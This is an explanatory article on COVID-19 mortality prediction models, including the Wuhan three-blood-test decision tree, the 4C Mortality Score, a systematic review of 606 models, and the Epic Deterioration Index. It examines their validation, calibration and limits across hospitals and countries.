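The team built the model on 375 patients from 10 January to 18 February 2020, of whom 174 died. It then tested the model on 110 patients from the following six days, of whom 13 died. All the patients were at the same hospital. Their records contained 76 measures, according to *An early warning tool for predicting mortality risk of COVID-19 patients* (2020), a later analysis of the same data.

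The program, XGBoost, builds gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether a blood value is above a certain number, and makes the same prediction for everyone who ends up in the same group. A single small tree makes many mistakes. Boosting adds a second small tree fitted to the errors of the first, then a third fitted to the errors that remain, and so on. After $m$ trees the prediction for a patient with measures $x$ is

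$$F_m(x)=F_{m-1}(x)+\eta f_m(x)$$

where $f_m$ is the newest tree and $\eta$ is a small number that limits the influence of any single tree. If the first tree underestimates the risk of patients with few lymphocytes, for example, the second can raise it. The program can also rank the measures by how much they improve the predictions.

The three measures that stood out were lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that leaks out of damaged cells; high-sensitivity C-reactive protein (hs-CRP), which rises with inflammation; and the percentage of white blood cells that are lymphocytes, immune cells that often become scarce in severe COVID-19. Yan and colleagues then ran XGBoost again with only these three measures and a single tree, so the final rule is an ordinary decision tree with no boosting.

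### One patient in the tree

The tree checks LDH first, then hs-CRP, then lymphocytes, and stops as soon as it reaches a prediction. The death rates below come from Trisotech's *COVID19 Model of Yan for Mortality*, a software version of the tree based on the paper's preprint.

| LDH (units per litre) | hs-CRP (mg per litre) | Lymphocytes | Prediction | Death rate in this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
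| 365 or more | not needed | not needed | Death | 98% |
| Below 365 | Below 41.2 | not needed | Survival | 0% |
| Below 365 | 41.2 or more | Above 14.7% | Survival | 25% |
| Below 365 | 41.2 or more | 14.7% or less | Death | 85% |

Suppose a hypothetical patient has an LDH of 320, an hs-CRP of 60 and 12% lymphocytes. The LDH is below 365, so the doctor checks hs-CRP next. That is above 41.2, so the doctor checks lymphocytes, which are below 14.7%, and the tree therefore predicts death.

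In *Do not forget interaction*, Zhou, Chen and Lei (2020) fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that gives a probability, to the same three measures from the same Wuhan patients. Their formula gives this patient about a 30% risk of death, far below their 80% threshold for predicting death. Two models fitted to the same data can therefore give opposite predictions for the same person.

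Zhou and colleagues also objected to the sharp thresholds. Suppose another patient has an hs-CRP of 30 and 20% lymphocytes. The rule puts this patient in the group in which nobody died if their LDH is 364, but in the group in which 98% died if it is 365. No laboratory test is precise enough to justify such a jump. Zhou and colleagues' formula gives a risk of about 15% at both LDH values.

### The reported accuracy

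Accounts of the paper usually report 100% accuracy for survival and 81% for death. The 81% fits a positive predictive value, with 13 deaths among the 16 patients predicted to die. It can't be the share of actual deaths that the tree predicted, because 10 of the 13 deaths would be 77% and 11 would be 85%. The other 94 patients were predicted to survive and all did, so the tree was right for 107 of 110 patients, or 97%.

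That is a very good result, though predicting survival for everyone would have been right for 88% of patients. The result also depends on few deaths. Even if a model correctly predicts 13 out of 13 deaths, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 75%.

The claim about timing is weaker. Zhou and colleagues report an average lead of 10.36 days for the tree and 11.30 days for their own model. Their measure counts days before discharge as well as days before death. Most of the test patients went home, so the average mainly reflects how long before discharge a model correctly predicted survival. It doesn't show how early a model can identify the patients who will die, which is what a doctor needs to know.

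### Blood samples taken close to the outcome

The most serious problem is the choice of blood samples. Yan and colleagues trained the tree on each patient's final sample, as Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2021) note in *Reliable and Interpretable Mortality Prediction With Strong Foresight in COVID-19 Patients*. That sample could come from the last day of life for a patient who died, but came from near the end of the stay for a survivor, who was by then almost well enough to leave. It is much easier to tell these patients apart than to tell which of two newly arrived patients will die. Choosing the final sample also requires hindsight, since nobody in an emergency department knows which sample will be a patient's last.

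In *Time-to-Death Longitudinal Characterization of Clinical Variables and Longitudinal Prediction of Mortality* (2021), Chen, Zhao and colleagues measured how much this matters. They fitted a separate model for each day before death or discharge, using 1,002 patients at Stony Brook University Hospital in New York, and tested the models on another 250. Their main version used seven measures, including the three from Wuhan. They also tested a version with four measures (LDH, lymphocytes, C-reactive protein and D-dimer, a marker of clotting) on the 375 Tongji patients. The table shows the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

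| Days before death or discharge | New York, seven measures | Wuhan, four measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

The ranking of patients by risk was almost perfect on the last day, but a week or more earlier it was only fair in New York and close to chance in Wuhan. The AUROC was just 0.59 with the New York patients' values at admission. The New York model identified only 12% of the patients who died when it was applied six days before the outcome.

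Late samples don't explain everything, however. The published version of the later Wuhan analysis, *An Early Warning Tool for Predicting Mortality Risk of COVID-19 Patients*, reports an AUROC of 0.97 from samples taken at admission. Chen and colleagues also found that, in the earliest samples, LDH, lymphocytes and C-reactive protein already differed between Tongji patients who died and those who survived. Their models may have done poorly on early Wuhan samples partly because the team had fitted them to New York data.

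### Very ill patients and recovering ones

A likely reason for the high accuracy at admission is the unusual mix of patients at Tongji, where 46% of the 375 died. Bai and colleagues studied 1,352 patients at Union Hospital, also in Wuhan, of whom 131 (9.7%) died. At Stony Brook, 14.5% died. The Tongji patients had severe infections, according to the study's preprint, and many of those who died may already have been close to death when they arrived.

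In *Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19* (2022), Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues compared the Tongji data with data from two of the rule's tests in Europe. The table gives the medians for patients who died, then for survivors.

| Patients | Age | LDH | C-reactive protein | Lymphocytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 70 and 51 | 558 and 251 | 113 and 19 | 6% and 24% |
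| Netherlands | 75 and 60 | 443 and 314 | 107 and 66 | 11% and 15% |
| France, intensive care | 64 and 58 | 493 and 389 | 146 and 136 | 9% and 9% |

In Wuhan, the LDH threshold of 365 fell in a wide gap between the patients who died and those who survived. Among the French intensive care patients, the typical survivor had an LDH above the threshold, so the tree's first test alone predicted death for more than half of the survivors. The other two measures hardly differed between the French patients who died and those who survived.

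The high death rate also inflated the tree's positive predictive value, which is the share of its predictions of death that were right. This was 79% on the Wuhan data that Chatterjee and colleagues used, where 45% of patients died. With the same error rates, it would have been 34% if 10% of patients had died.

### Tests in New York, Europe and India

Three groups published tests of the rule in the same journal. Barish and colleagues tested it on patients in New York, Dupuis and colleagues on intensive care patients in France, and Quanjel, van Holten and colleagues on patients in the Netherlands, in *Replication of a mortality prediction model in Dutch patients with COVID-19*. Makhija, Bhatia and colleagues (2021) also tested it at two COVID-19 hospitals in New Delhi, in *Challenges in the application of a mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*.

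The Indian counts below are calculated from Makhija and colleagues' percentages, and the other counts from Chatterjee and colleagues' percentages. For this rule, the values listed as sensitivity and specificity in Chatterjee and colleagues' table match the numbers of deaths only if they are actually the negative and positive predictive values, respectively, so the counts are based on that reading.

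| Patients | Deaths predicted | Survivors predicted to die | Predictions of death that were right | All predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan (344) | 144 of 154 | 38 of 190 | 79% | 86% |
| Netherlands (305) | 53 of 61 | 147 of 244 | 27% | 49% |
| France (116) | 39 of 42 | 61 of 74 | 39% | 45% |
| India (120) | 22 of 25 | 33 of 95 | 40% | 70% |

The tree predicted most of the deaths everywhere, but it also predicted death for far too many patients who survived. In the Netherlands it put 200 of 305 patients in the high-risk group, and a hospital can't give two-thirds of its patients priority. Predicting survival for every Dutch patient would have been right 80% of the time.

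The rule performed similarly in India and the Netherlands when both tests are judged by the same measures. It correctly predicted 88% of deaths in India and 87% in the Netherlands, and in both places most of the patients it predicted would die survived. Makhija and colleagues thought their result was the opposite of the Dutch one, because the rule seemed to predict death well in India and badly in the Netherlands. The apparent contradiction probably came from comparing the share of deaths that the rule predicted in one country with the share of its death predictions that were correct in the other.

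Barish and colleagues tested the rule on New York patients and reported its "limited clinical utility" in the title of their paper. STAT News was probably referring to the same test when it described a Wuhan model as "no better than a roll of the dice" for New York patients. AONL's *COVID-19 severity prediction tools limited by inadequate datasets*, a summary for nurse managers, quotes that phrase.

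Yan's team replied in the journal's January 2021 issue, in a piece listed as *External validation demonstrates limited clinical utility of the interpretable mortality prediction model* (2021). The team had already conceded in the original paper that researchers would need to repeat the procedure to improve accuracy as more data became available.

### Why the thresholds failed

In the Indian test, the tree correctly predicted survival for 21 of the 23 survivors with mild illness and 31 of the 42 with moderate illness, but for only 10 of the 30 with severe illness. The tree was therefore partly separating severe illness from mild illness. That is useful in a mixed group of patients, but much less so in intensive care, where everyone is severely ill and doctors most need help with decisions.

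Laboratories also measure LDH with two kinds of kit that give different numbers. According to Makhija and colleagues, the normal range is 135 to 250 with one and 240 to 480 with the other. The Tongji laboratory most likely used the first, which makes 365 clearly abnormal. With the second, 365 is in the middle of the normal range, so a healthy person could fall into the group with a 98% death rate. Makhija and colleagues converted their values before running the test, but a doctor who found the tree in a journal might not know to do so. Makhija and colleagues also suggest that inherited differences in LDH levels between populations may have contributed, but they didn't test this.

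Many hospitals couldn't have used the rule. Makhija and colleagues had records for 841 patients, but only 120 had all the necessary results. Those 120 may also have been sicker than the rest, as tested patients often are.

### What the blood measures still add

The three measures are related to the risk of death, but how strongly depends on the patients and on when the blood is taken. Age is a useful comparison because it is easy to record. Chatterjee and colleagues found that age alone had an AUROC of 0.78 among the Dutch patients, against 0.63 for the Wuhan rule. AUROC favors age here because a yes-or-no rule can't rank patients within each group. But even with a single age threshold, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 0.75, against 0.63 for the rule.

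Blood measures predicted death better when Chatterjee and colleagues combined them with age in a new model without fixed thresholds. The model could use only age, sex, C-reactive protein and LDH, because the data sets had no other measures in common. Its AUROC was 0.91 in Wuhan, compared with 0.83 for age alone, and 0.81 in the Netherlands, compared with 0.78 for age alone. In French intensive care, it was 0.66, compared with 0.65 for age alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

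Bai and colleagues built a new model for use at admission. It uses five measures: the three from Wuhan, the number of neutrophils (another kind of white blood cell) and an enzyme related to LDH. They tested it on 81 patients in Würzburg, Germany, and report an accuracy above 90% and an AUROC above 0.85. The model's ranking of patients by risk is encouraging, but only nine of them died, so predicting that everyone would survive would have been 89% accurate.

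The measures were much less useful in a study of critically ill patients in Brescia, Italy. Masvekar, Kosa and colleagues (2022), in *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality*, fitted a new model with age, sex, LDH, lymphocyte count and C-reactive protein. Its AUROC was 0.91 in the 30 patients used to build it but 0.60 in a later group of 62 critically ill patients. Thirty patients are too few to fit five inputs reliably, but the drop also matches the French result.

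The timing of blood tests also mattered in Japan, where an analysis of the country's COVID-19 registry, *Serum Lactate Dehydrogenase Level One Week after Admission Is the Strongest Predictor*, found that LDH on the eighth day was the best predictor of death. The share of lymphocytes on the same day was the second-best predictor among the laboratory values. A doctor can use this to reassess a patient who is still in hospital after a week, but not to decide whom to admit.

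## The 4C Mortality Score and the review of 606 prognostic models

The Wuhan rule came from 375 patients at one hospital. In the same months, a British research group was collecting records from 260 hospitals across England, Scotland and Wales, which it used to build the 4C Mortality Score. The score uses eight items that doctors can usually record on the day of admission to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital. It is a conventional statistical model converted into points that a doctor can add up on paper.

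*Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19* (Knight, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Coronavirus Clinical Characterisation Consortium (hence 4C) built the score on 35,463 patients, 32.2% of whom died. The consortium is part of ISARIC, an international network for studying severe infections. It then tested the score on 22,361 patients who joined the study after 20 May 2020, 30.1% of whom died. The team left out patients admitted less than four weeks before it closed the dataset on 29 June. Both groups therefore came from Britain's first wave, which made this a fairly easy test.

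### From 41 measurements to eight

The team started with 41 candidate measurements. It merged the patients' other long-term illnesses into a single count and dropped 13 that were missing too often, which left 21 measurements. It then picked the eight that best explained who died and divided each into bands, such as ages 60 to 69, based on how the risk of death changed with its value.

To weight the bands, the team used a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. If $p$ is the risk of death and each $x_j$ is 1 when a patient falls in band $j$ and 0 otherwise, the model is

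$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_jx_j$$

An ordinary regression chooses the weights $\beta_j$ that make the observed deaths most likely. The lasso also charges a price for large weights by minimising

$$-\ln L(\beta)+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the data and $\lambda$ sets the price. A weight stays large only if the data strongly support it, which makes the model less likely to fit accidents in the data. The team then scaled and rounded the weights to whole points.

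| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | 50–59: 2; 60–69: 4; 70–79: 6; 80 or over: 7 |
| Sex | Male: 1 |
| Other long-term illnesses | One: 1; two or more: 2 |
| Breaths per minute | 20–29: 1; 30 or more: 2 |
| Oxygen saturation on room air | Below 92%: 2 |
| Consciousness (Glasgow coma scale) | Below 15, the score of a fully alert person: 2 |
| Urea (mmol per litre), which rises when the kidneys struggle | 7–14: 1; above 14: 3 |
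| C-reactive protein (mg per litre) | 50–99: 1; 100 or more: 2 |

A hypothetical 74-year-old man with diabetes is alert, takes 24 breaths a minute and has an oxygen saturation of 90%, a urea level of 8 and a C-reactive protein level of 120. He gets 6 points for age, 2 each for oxygen saturation and C-reactive protein, and 1 each for sex, diabetes, breathing rate and urea, for a total of 14 out of 21.

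Knight and colleagues sorted patients into four risk groups. Their counts at different cut-offs also give the death rate in narrower bands:

| Score | Risk group | Patients in the test | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Low | 1,650 | 1.2% |
| 4–8 | Intermediate | 4,889 | 9.9% |
| 9–10 | High | 3,497 | 21% |
| 11–12 | High | 4,256 | 30% |
| 13–14 | High | 3,911 | 42% |
| 15–16 | Very high | 2,579 | 55% |
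| 17–18 | Very high | 1,198 | 70% |
| 19–21 | Very high | 381 | 80% |

The man's risk is about 42%. Each extra point raises the odds of death by roughly 30%, a gradation the Wuhan rule lacked. A doctor who looked only at the groups would wrongly think that one more point doubled his risk, because the death rate was 31.4% in his group and 61.5% in the very high group.

Knight and colleagues suggested that low-risk patients might not need to stay in hospital. That would free few beds, because only 7.4% of patients scored 3 or less. A high score doesn't show that a patient should get an intensive care bed, because a third of the points can come from age alone, and a frail 85-year-old may be very likely to die with or without a ventilator.

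### The same patients, given to XGBoost

Knight and colleagues also trained XGBoost, the boosted-tree program behind the Wuhan rule, on the same data. They gave it every candidate measurement that was not missing too often, and entered each major illness separately instead of as a count. The comparison is unusually informative because both models had the same patients and outcome.

| Model | AUROC in the test | Brier score in the test |
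|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score | 0.767 | 0.171 |
| XGBoost | 0.779 | 0.197 |

XGBoost ranked patients by risk slightly better than the 4C Mortality Score. Out of 1,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it would rank the patient who died as higher risk in about 12 more pairs. Some of that gain probably came from its extra inputs, and some from using exact values where the score uses bands.

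The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted risk $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a death and 0 for survival:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Giving every patient the average risk of 30.1% would score 0.210, so the points score cut this error by about 19% and XGBoost by only 6%. XGBoost's poor result is weak evidence about boosted trees in general, because the team trained the program to classify patients correctly and tuned it for AUROC, and neither goal rewards accurate risk percentages.

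XGBoost had plenty of data, with more than 11,000 deaths to learn from. Its lead was probably small because routine admission measurements contain few complicated patterns that a sum of points would miss. X-rays or hours of continuous monitoring might contain more, but the experiment didn't include them. For these eight items and similar measurements, the gain from machine learning was too small to justify using a computer at the bedside, where staff were wearing protective equipment.

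The score also ranked patients better than 15 existing scores, though it had the advantage of being tested in the same hospital network where it was developed. The closest was E-CURB65, an older pneumonia score, with an AUROC of 0.764 against 0.774 for 4C among patients with complete records. Other scores built for COVID-19 did worse, at 0.63 to 0.73.

### What the 606 were

The 4C score was one of many prediction models developed for covid-19. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reviewed such models in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, published in the *BMJ*, and updated the review four times, most recently in July 2022. The final version covers studies published up to February 2021. Its count of 606 prognostic models consists of 381 new models and 225 tests of existing models on other patients.

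The reviewers rated each model with PROBAST, a checklist for the risk of bias, meaning the risk that a study's design or analysis made the model look better than it is. They rated 545 models as high risk, 32 as unclear and 29 as low. The published results of a high-risk model are a poor guide to how well it predicts, though it may still predict well.

Of the 29, seven were new models and the other 22 were tests from one study at one London hospital. The new models were four Qcovid models, which estimate the risk of hospital admission or death for people in the general population; the PRIEST score for emergency departments; a model by Carr and colleagues; and 4C Deterioration, which is related to the 4C Mortality Score. 4C Deterioration predicts whether a patient will need breathing support or critical care, or die, which makes it more relevant to planning beds.

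The 4C Mortality Score was not among the 29, and the reviewers list a paper by Knight and colleagues among those with unclear calibration plots. *A Systematic Review of Predictor Composition, Outcomes, Risk of Bias, and Validation* (2024) used the same checklist but reached a different conclusion. It found 242 scores, examined 49 in depth, rated five as low risk and recommended only the 4C Mortality Score for clinical use. The checklist evidently leaves room for judgement, so a "high risk" label on a single model deserves less weight than the overall pattern.

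### How the common faults mislead

Samples were too small for 67% of the 606 models. The median dataset for building a model had 414 patients, of whom 74 had the outcome being predicted. If a team with 74 deaths tests 40 blood measures that have nothing to do with survival, about two will look like predictors by chance at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

A model that includes such chance patterns is overfitted, so it predicts better for the patients it was built on than for others. Researchers can estimate the overfitting by repeatedly rebuilding the model on random resamples of their data, but Wynants and colleagues found that 41% had not properly allowed for it. The Xie score, from China, had an AUROC of 0.98 in its original study and 0.73 among Knight and colleagues' British patients. A different mix of patients may explain part of that drop.

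Some teams excluded patients who were still in hospital when the study ended. Suppose 100 patients enter hospital, and by the end of the study 20 have died, 30 have gone home and 50 are still there. A team that drops the 50 will report a death rate of 40%. If 10 of the 50 die later, the true rate is 30%. Excluding these patients can also inflate the AUROC, because it leaves only those who died or recovered quickly, and they are easier to tell apart than those who stayed longer.

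Knight and colleagues made the opposite choice and counted patients with no recorded outcome after four weeks as survivors. These patients made up only 3.3% of the test group. Even if all of them had died, the death rate would have been 33.4% instead of 30.1%.

Only about a quarter of the models came with a calibration plot. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the predicted outcome occurred in 40% or 10% of patients given a 40% risk. In addition, 69% of the new models were published without the equation that another team would need to test them.

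Many of these faults were avoidable. For a quarter of the 606 models, the reviewers found fault only with the statistical analysis, not with the patients, the predictors or the outcome.

### Twenty-two models at one London hospital

In the London study, *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models*, Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020) rebuilt 22 published models and applied them to 411 adults admitted to University College Hospital with COVID-19 between February and April 2020. Of these, 180 deteriorated, which the team defined as dying or starting breathing support beyond ordinary oxygen. In all, 115 died.

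The team also tested single measurements. The table shows those that did best, with a selection of the models.

| Model or measurement | Outcome | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS2, a general hospital warning score | Deterioration within a day | 0.78 |
| Carr | Deterioration within 14 days | 0.78 |
| Oxygen saturation alone | Deterioration in hospital | 0.76 |
| Huang | Deterioration in hospital | 0.67 |
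| Xie | Death in hospital | 0.76 |
| Age alone | Death in hospital | 0.76 |
| CURB65, a pneumonia score | Death within 30 days | 0.75 |
| Hu | Death in hospital | 0.74 |
| Wuhan three-blood-test rule | Death | 0.58 |

Age alone ranked patients as well as the best mortality model, and neither of the top two deterioration models was clearly better than an oxygen reading from a finger clip. With 411 patients, each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction, so the difference between 0.78 and 0.76 could be due to chance. Both are clearly higher than the Wuhan rule's 0.58, although the hospital had measured LDH, the first item in that rule, in fewer than half of the patients.

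Every COVID-19 model that gave risk as a percentage was poorly calibrated. Huang's model overestimated the odds of deterioration by a factor of about 70 on average, partly because it was based on a broader definition of severe disease.

Gupta and colleagues then asked whether using the models would lead to better decisions. They calculated net benefit, which subtracts the harm of false alarms from the gain of correct ones:

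$$\text{Net benefit}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{N}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here $t$ is the risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who acts at a 20% risk accepts four false alarms for each patient correctly treated, so each false alarm cancels a quarter of the benefit of a correct treatment. Suppose that 280 of 1,000 patients will die, and a model flags 400, of whom 200 will die. Its net benefit is 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.15. Treating everyone gives 0.28 − 0.72 × 0.25, or 0.10, so using the model is better than treating everyone.

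Gupta and colleagues found that none of the 22 models had a consistently higher net benefit than oxygen saturation or age alone, and they recommended none of the COVID-19 models for routine use. They tested the models before the 4C Mortality Score was available, so their result doesn't cover it.

### The pooled test in 18 countries

Data from a single hospital can't show how much a model's performance varies from place to place. In *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022) tested eight models on the pooled records of 46,914 patients from 18 countries. They divided the data into 27 clusters, each a hospital, a group of patients or a country, and measured performance separately in each.

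The table shows the four best models. The range in brackets is a 95% prediction interval, which is meant to contain the result at a new site. The third column gives observed deaths divided by predicted deaths, so a value below 1 means the model predicted too many.

| Model | AUROC | Actual deaths ÷ predicted deaths | Calibration slope | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score | 0.80 (0.72 to 0.86) | 0.71 (0.21 to 2.39) | 1.22 (0.63 to 1.80) | 6 |
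| Wang clinical model | 0.77 (0.63 to 0.87) | 0.65 (0.23 to 1.89) | 0.50 (0.34 to 0.66) | 24 |
| Xie | 0.75 (0.58 to 0.86) | 0.96 (0.21 to 4.28) | 0.45 (−0.07 to 0.96) | 9 |
| Hu | 0.74 (0.41 to 0.92) | 0.61 (0.15 to 2.48) | 0.32 (−0.34 to 0.98) | 16 |

The other four models had an average AUROC below 0.70. The 4C score ranked patients best, with the least variation in ranking performance between sites, and it was the only one of the eight models that did about as well as in its original study. But its calibration varied so much that a hospital where it predicted 100 deaths could plausibly have seen anywhere from 21 to 239.

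The calibration slope shows whether a model's risks are too extreme. It is the $b$ in

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{actual}}}{1-p_{\text{actual}}}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{predicted}}}{1-p_{\text{predicted}}}$$

Perfect predictions have $a=0$ and $b=1$. With Xie's slope of 0.45 and $a=0$, 73% of patients with a predicted risk of 90% would die, as would 21% of those with a predicted risk of 5%. On average, Xie's model still predicted almost exactly the right number of deaths, because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. A slope this far below 1 is a typical sign of overfitting. The 4C score's predicted risks were instead slightly too moderate.

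The Wang clinical model, from Wuhan, uses only age, high blood pressure and heart disease, but it ranked patients almost as well as the 4C score. Because it needs so little data, the team could test it in 24 clusters. Only six had the data for the 4C score, which makes the 4C score's lead less certain.

Missing measurements are a bigger obstacle in poorer countries. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* started with 144 models suitable for hospital patients in low- and middle-income countries. The available records lacked the predictors for 94 of them, and after other exclusions the team could test only four, which did not include the 4C score.

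### "None of them helped"

The best-known verdict on this work is MIT Technology Review's July 2021 article *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid*, whose headline continued "None of them helped". The article relied partly on the *BMJ* review, which had by then covered 232 models, found none fit for clinical use and picked out two as promising. It also cited a review by Derek Driggs of the University of Cambridge and colleagues, who found that none of 415 tools for reading chest scans were fit for clinical use. Driggs's group had trained a model that learned to predict severe illness from whether a patient was lying down for the scan, because the sickest patients usually were.

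The article's other source was a report by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, on workshops it held in late 2020. According to MIT Technology Review, the consensus there was that AI tools had made little, if any, impact. But participants credited much of the success of data analytics to permissive regulation during the emergency, according to Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm that summarised the report.

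This evidence does not fully support the headline. The reviews judged whether published studies gave good reason to trust a model, and the workshops collected experts' opinions. None of them measured what happened to patients when doctors used a tool. Laure Wynants, who led the *BMJ* review, told the magazine that some hospitals had signed nondisclosure agreements with vendors, so outsiders often couldn't find out which tools were in use. That secrecy makes it hard to show that a tool did harm, as Wynants feared, or that it did no good.

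The verdict was also out of date for prognostic models. The version of the *BMJ* review that was current in July 2021 covered studies found up to 1 July 2020, two months before Knight and colleagues published the 4C score. By the time the article came out, the score had passed a much larger test. *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* followed 76,588 patients in 306 British hospitals from August 2020 to February 2021. The AUROC was 0.78 for the mortality score and 0.76 for 4C Deterioration, and varied little between regions. Calibration held even though the death rate had fallen to 17.4%, which suggests that the hospitals were admitting patients with lower scores and that the risk at a given score had changed little.

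But the models that performed well are weak evidence for AI. The 4C Mortality Score, Carr's model and Xie's model are all logistic regressions, and PRIEST adds age, sex and a measure of everyday functioning to NEWS2. The article's scepticism was largely justified if "AI tools" means machine learning, but "none" was too strong if the term includes any statistical model for COVID-19 patients. Even so, good predictions alone don't prove that the 4C score saved lives or beds.

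Wynants's criticism of wasted effort has held up best. Hundreds of teams built similar models from similar data, when many could have tested and improved an existing one.

### After vaccines and Omicron

Knight and colleagues fitted the score to unvaccinated patients infected with the original virus, when few effective treatments existed. Steroids, vaccines, antiviral drugs and the Omicron variant have since lowered the risk of death. Wynants and colleagues expected such changes to affect calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, more than the ranking of patients by risk.

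De Vito, Colpani and colleagues (2023), in *Is the 4C Score Still a Valid Item to Predict In-Hospital Mortality*, found this pattern at an Italian university hospital. They studied 1,186 patients from January to July 2022, when Omicron was dominant. About 79% had received at least one vaccine dose. The AUROC was 0.78, as good as in 2020, but far fewer patients died at each level of the score:

| Risk group | Died, Britain 2020 | Died, Italy 2022 |
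|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Intermediate | 9.9% | 4.3% |
| High | 31.4% | 13.9% |
| Very high | 61.5% | 41.7% |

At the British death rates, about 312 of the Italian patients would have died, almost twice the actual 160. The variant and the vaccines may not explain the whole gap, because the hospital may already have differed from British hospitals before Omicron, and about a fifth of its patients had caught the virus in hospital.

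The odds of death fell to between 35% and 45% of their British level in the three groups with enough deaths to compare, so a single correction would remove most of the error. Multiplying all the odds by 0.4, by setting $a$ to about −0.9 in the calibration equation and leaving $b$ at 1, gives death rates of 4.2%, 15.5% and 39% in those groups, close to the observed rates.

Other studies support the score's ability to rank patients by risk of death but show that this ability varies. *External Validation of the 4C Mortality Score and the qSOFA* reports a preliminary AUROC of 0.813 for 685 German patients from November 2020 to March 2022, a period that included the Alpha, Delta and Omicron variants. *Performance of Risk Scores in SARS-CoV-2 Infection* compared five scores and found 4C the best at predicting death, with an AUROC of 0.885. It also cites a Canadian study in which the score's AUROC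 fell below 0.80 in the second and third waves.

The 4C score performed less well in the most detailed recent test, *Validation of CURB-65, CRB-65, NEWS2, qSOFA, and 4C scores for predicting mortality* (Valderrama-Beltrán, Cuervo-Rojas and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 7,973 patients at seven Colombian emergency departments between March 2020 and September 2021, of whom 11.3% died within 30 days. The 4C score again outperformed the others, but its AUROC was only 0.71, against 0.69 for CURB-65 and 0.63 for NEWS2. These patients were younger than the British ones, with a median age of about 61 instead of 73 to 76, which gives a score that depends so heavily on age less information for predicting deaths.

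The 4C score was also badly calibrated in Colombia. It predicted too few deaths among low-risk patients and too many among the rest, and it overestimated risk more after doctors began to use steroids routinely in July 2020. Its ability to rank patients by risk hardly changed after that, or after vaccination began in April 2021. The data end before the Omicron variant appeared.

Valderrama-Beltrán and colleagues recalibrated the score by estimating both $a$ and $b$ from their own patients. The predicted number of deaths then matched the actual number, but this was guaranteed because they fitted and checked the correction on the same data. A hospital that recalibrated the score today would need to check it on later patients, and to repeat both steps when treatments or variants changed again.

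## The Epic Deterioration Index: a severity score used on hospital wards

Doctors calculate the 4C Mortality Score once, around the day of admission. But a COVID-19 patient who is stable on Monday may need a ventilator by Wednesday, so doctors also wanted an estimate that was updated during the stay. Many American hospitals already had one in their software, the Epic Deterioration Index. It was offered by Epic Systems, whose electronic records reportedly cover nearly 180 million Americans. Hospitals began using the index for COVID-19 in spring 2020, before anyone had published a peer-reviewed test of it on patients of any kind.

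### What goes into the score

The index runs from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk that, within the next 12 to 38 hours, the patient will die or need resuscitation, intensive care or a visit from the hospital's rapid-response team. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from admission to discharge.

The Epic Deterioration Index uses the patient's age and five vital signs: blood pressure, temperature, pulse, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. It also uses nurses' records of the patient's level of consciousness, neurological state, heart rhythm and need for oxygen, along with seven blood values, including potassium, acidity and white cell count. The index uses only the latest value of each input, so one unusual reading can change the score sharply even if the previous ten were normal.

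Epic developed the index using data from more than 130,000 hospital stays at three healthcare organisations between 2012 and 2016, so none of those patients had COVID-19. The company calls it machine learning but has not published the formula or the weights, as *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* points out. In contrast, the method for calculating NEWS, the British warning score, is public. Outsiders can compare the index with patients' outcomes, but they can't tell why one patient scores 70 and another 50.

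### Use before validation

Epic's press release of 22 April 2020, *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients*, said that hundreds of hospitals were using the model and quoted a doctor as saying it was "helping save lives". According to KFF Health News' *‘Err On The Side Of Patient Care’*, STAT reported the same month that dozens of hospitals were using it for COVID-19 patients while many were still struggling to validate it.

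In May, Epic (2020) announced that 21 organisations were using the index for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients, and gave some results from one of them, Parkview Health. Of the patients there with scores in the middle zone, 75% eventually went to intensive care. This figure is hard to judge, because Epic didn't say how many patients it covered or how many with low scores also went to intensive care. In more than 40% of the cases in which a patient needed a ventilator, the index had shown a high risk more than three hours earlier; in the rest, the warning came later or not at all.

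In early 2021, Elise Reuter of MedCity News asked 80 hospitals about their use of machine learning or automated decision systems in their pandemic response. *In scramble to respond to Covid-19* (Reuter, 2021) reports that only 26 answered, and 12 of those had used such systems. Epic's index was among the most common. Duke Health and the University of California, San Francisco had decided against such models, and Duke's chief officer for data quality doubted that a model suited to one month's conditions would still suit the next month's.

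### The Michigan test

The first published evaluation came from the University of Michigan. Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*, studied 392 hospital stays by adults with COVID-19 between 9 March and 20 May 2020. They left out patients who went straight to intensive care. The hospital's software had been calculating the index since 2018, but doctors couldn't see it, so it can't have influenced treatment.

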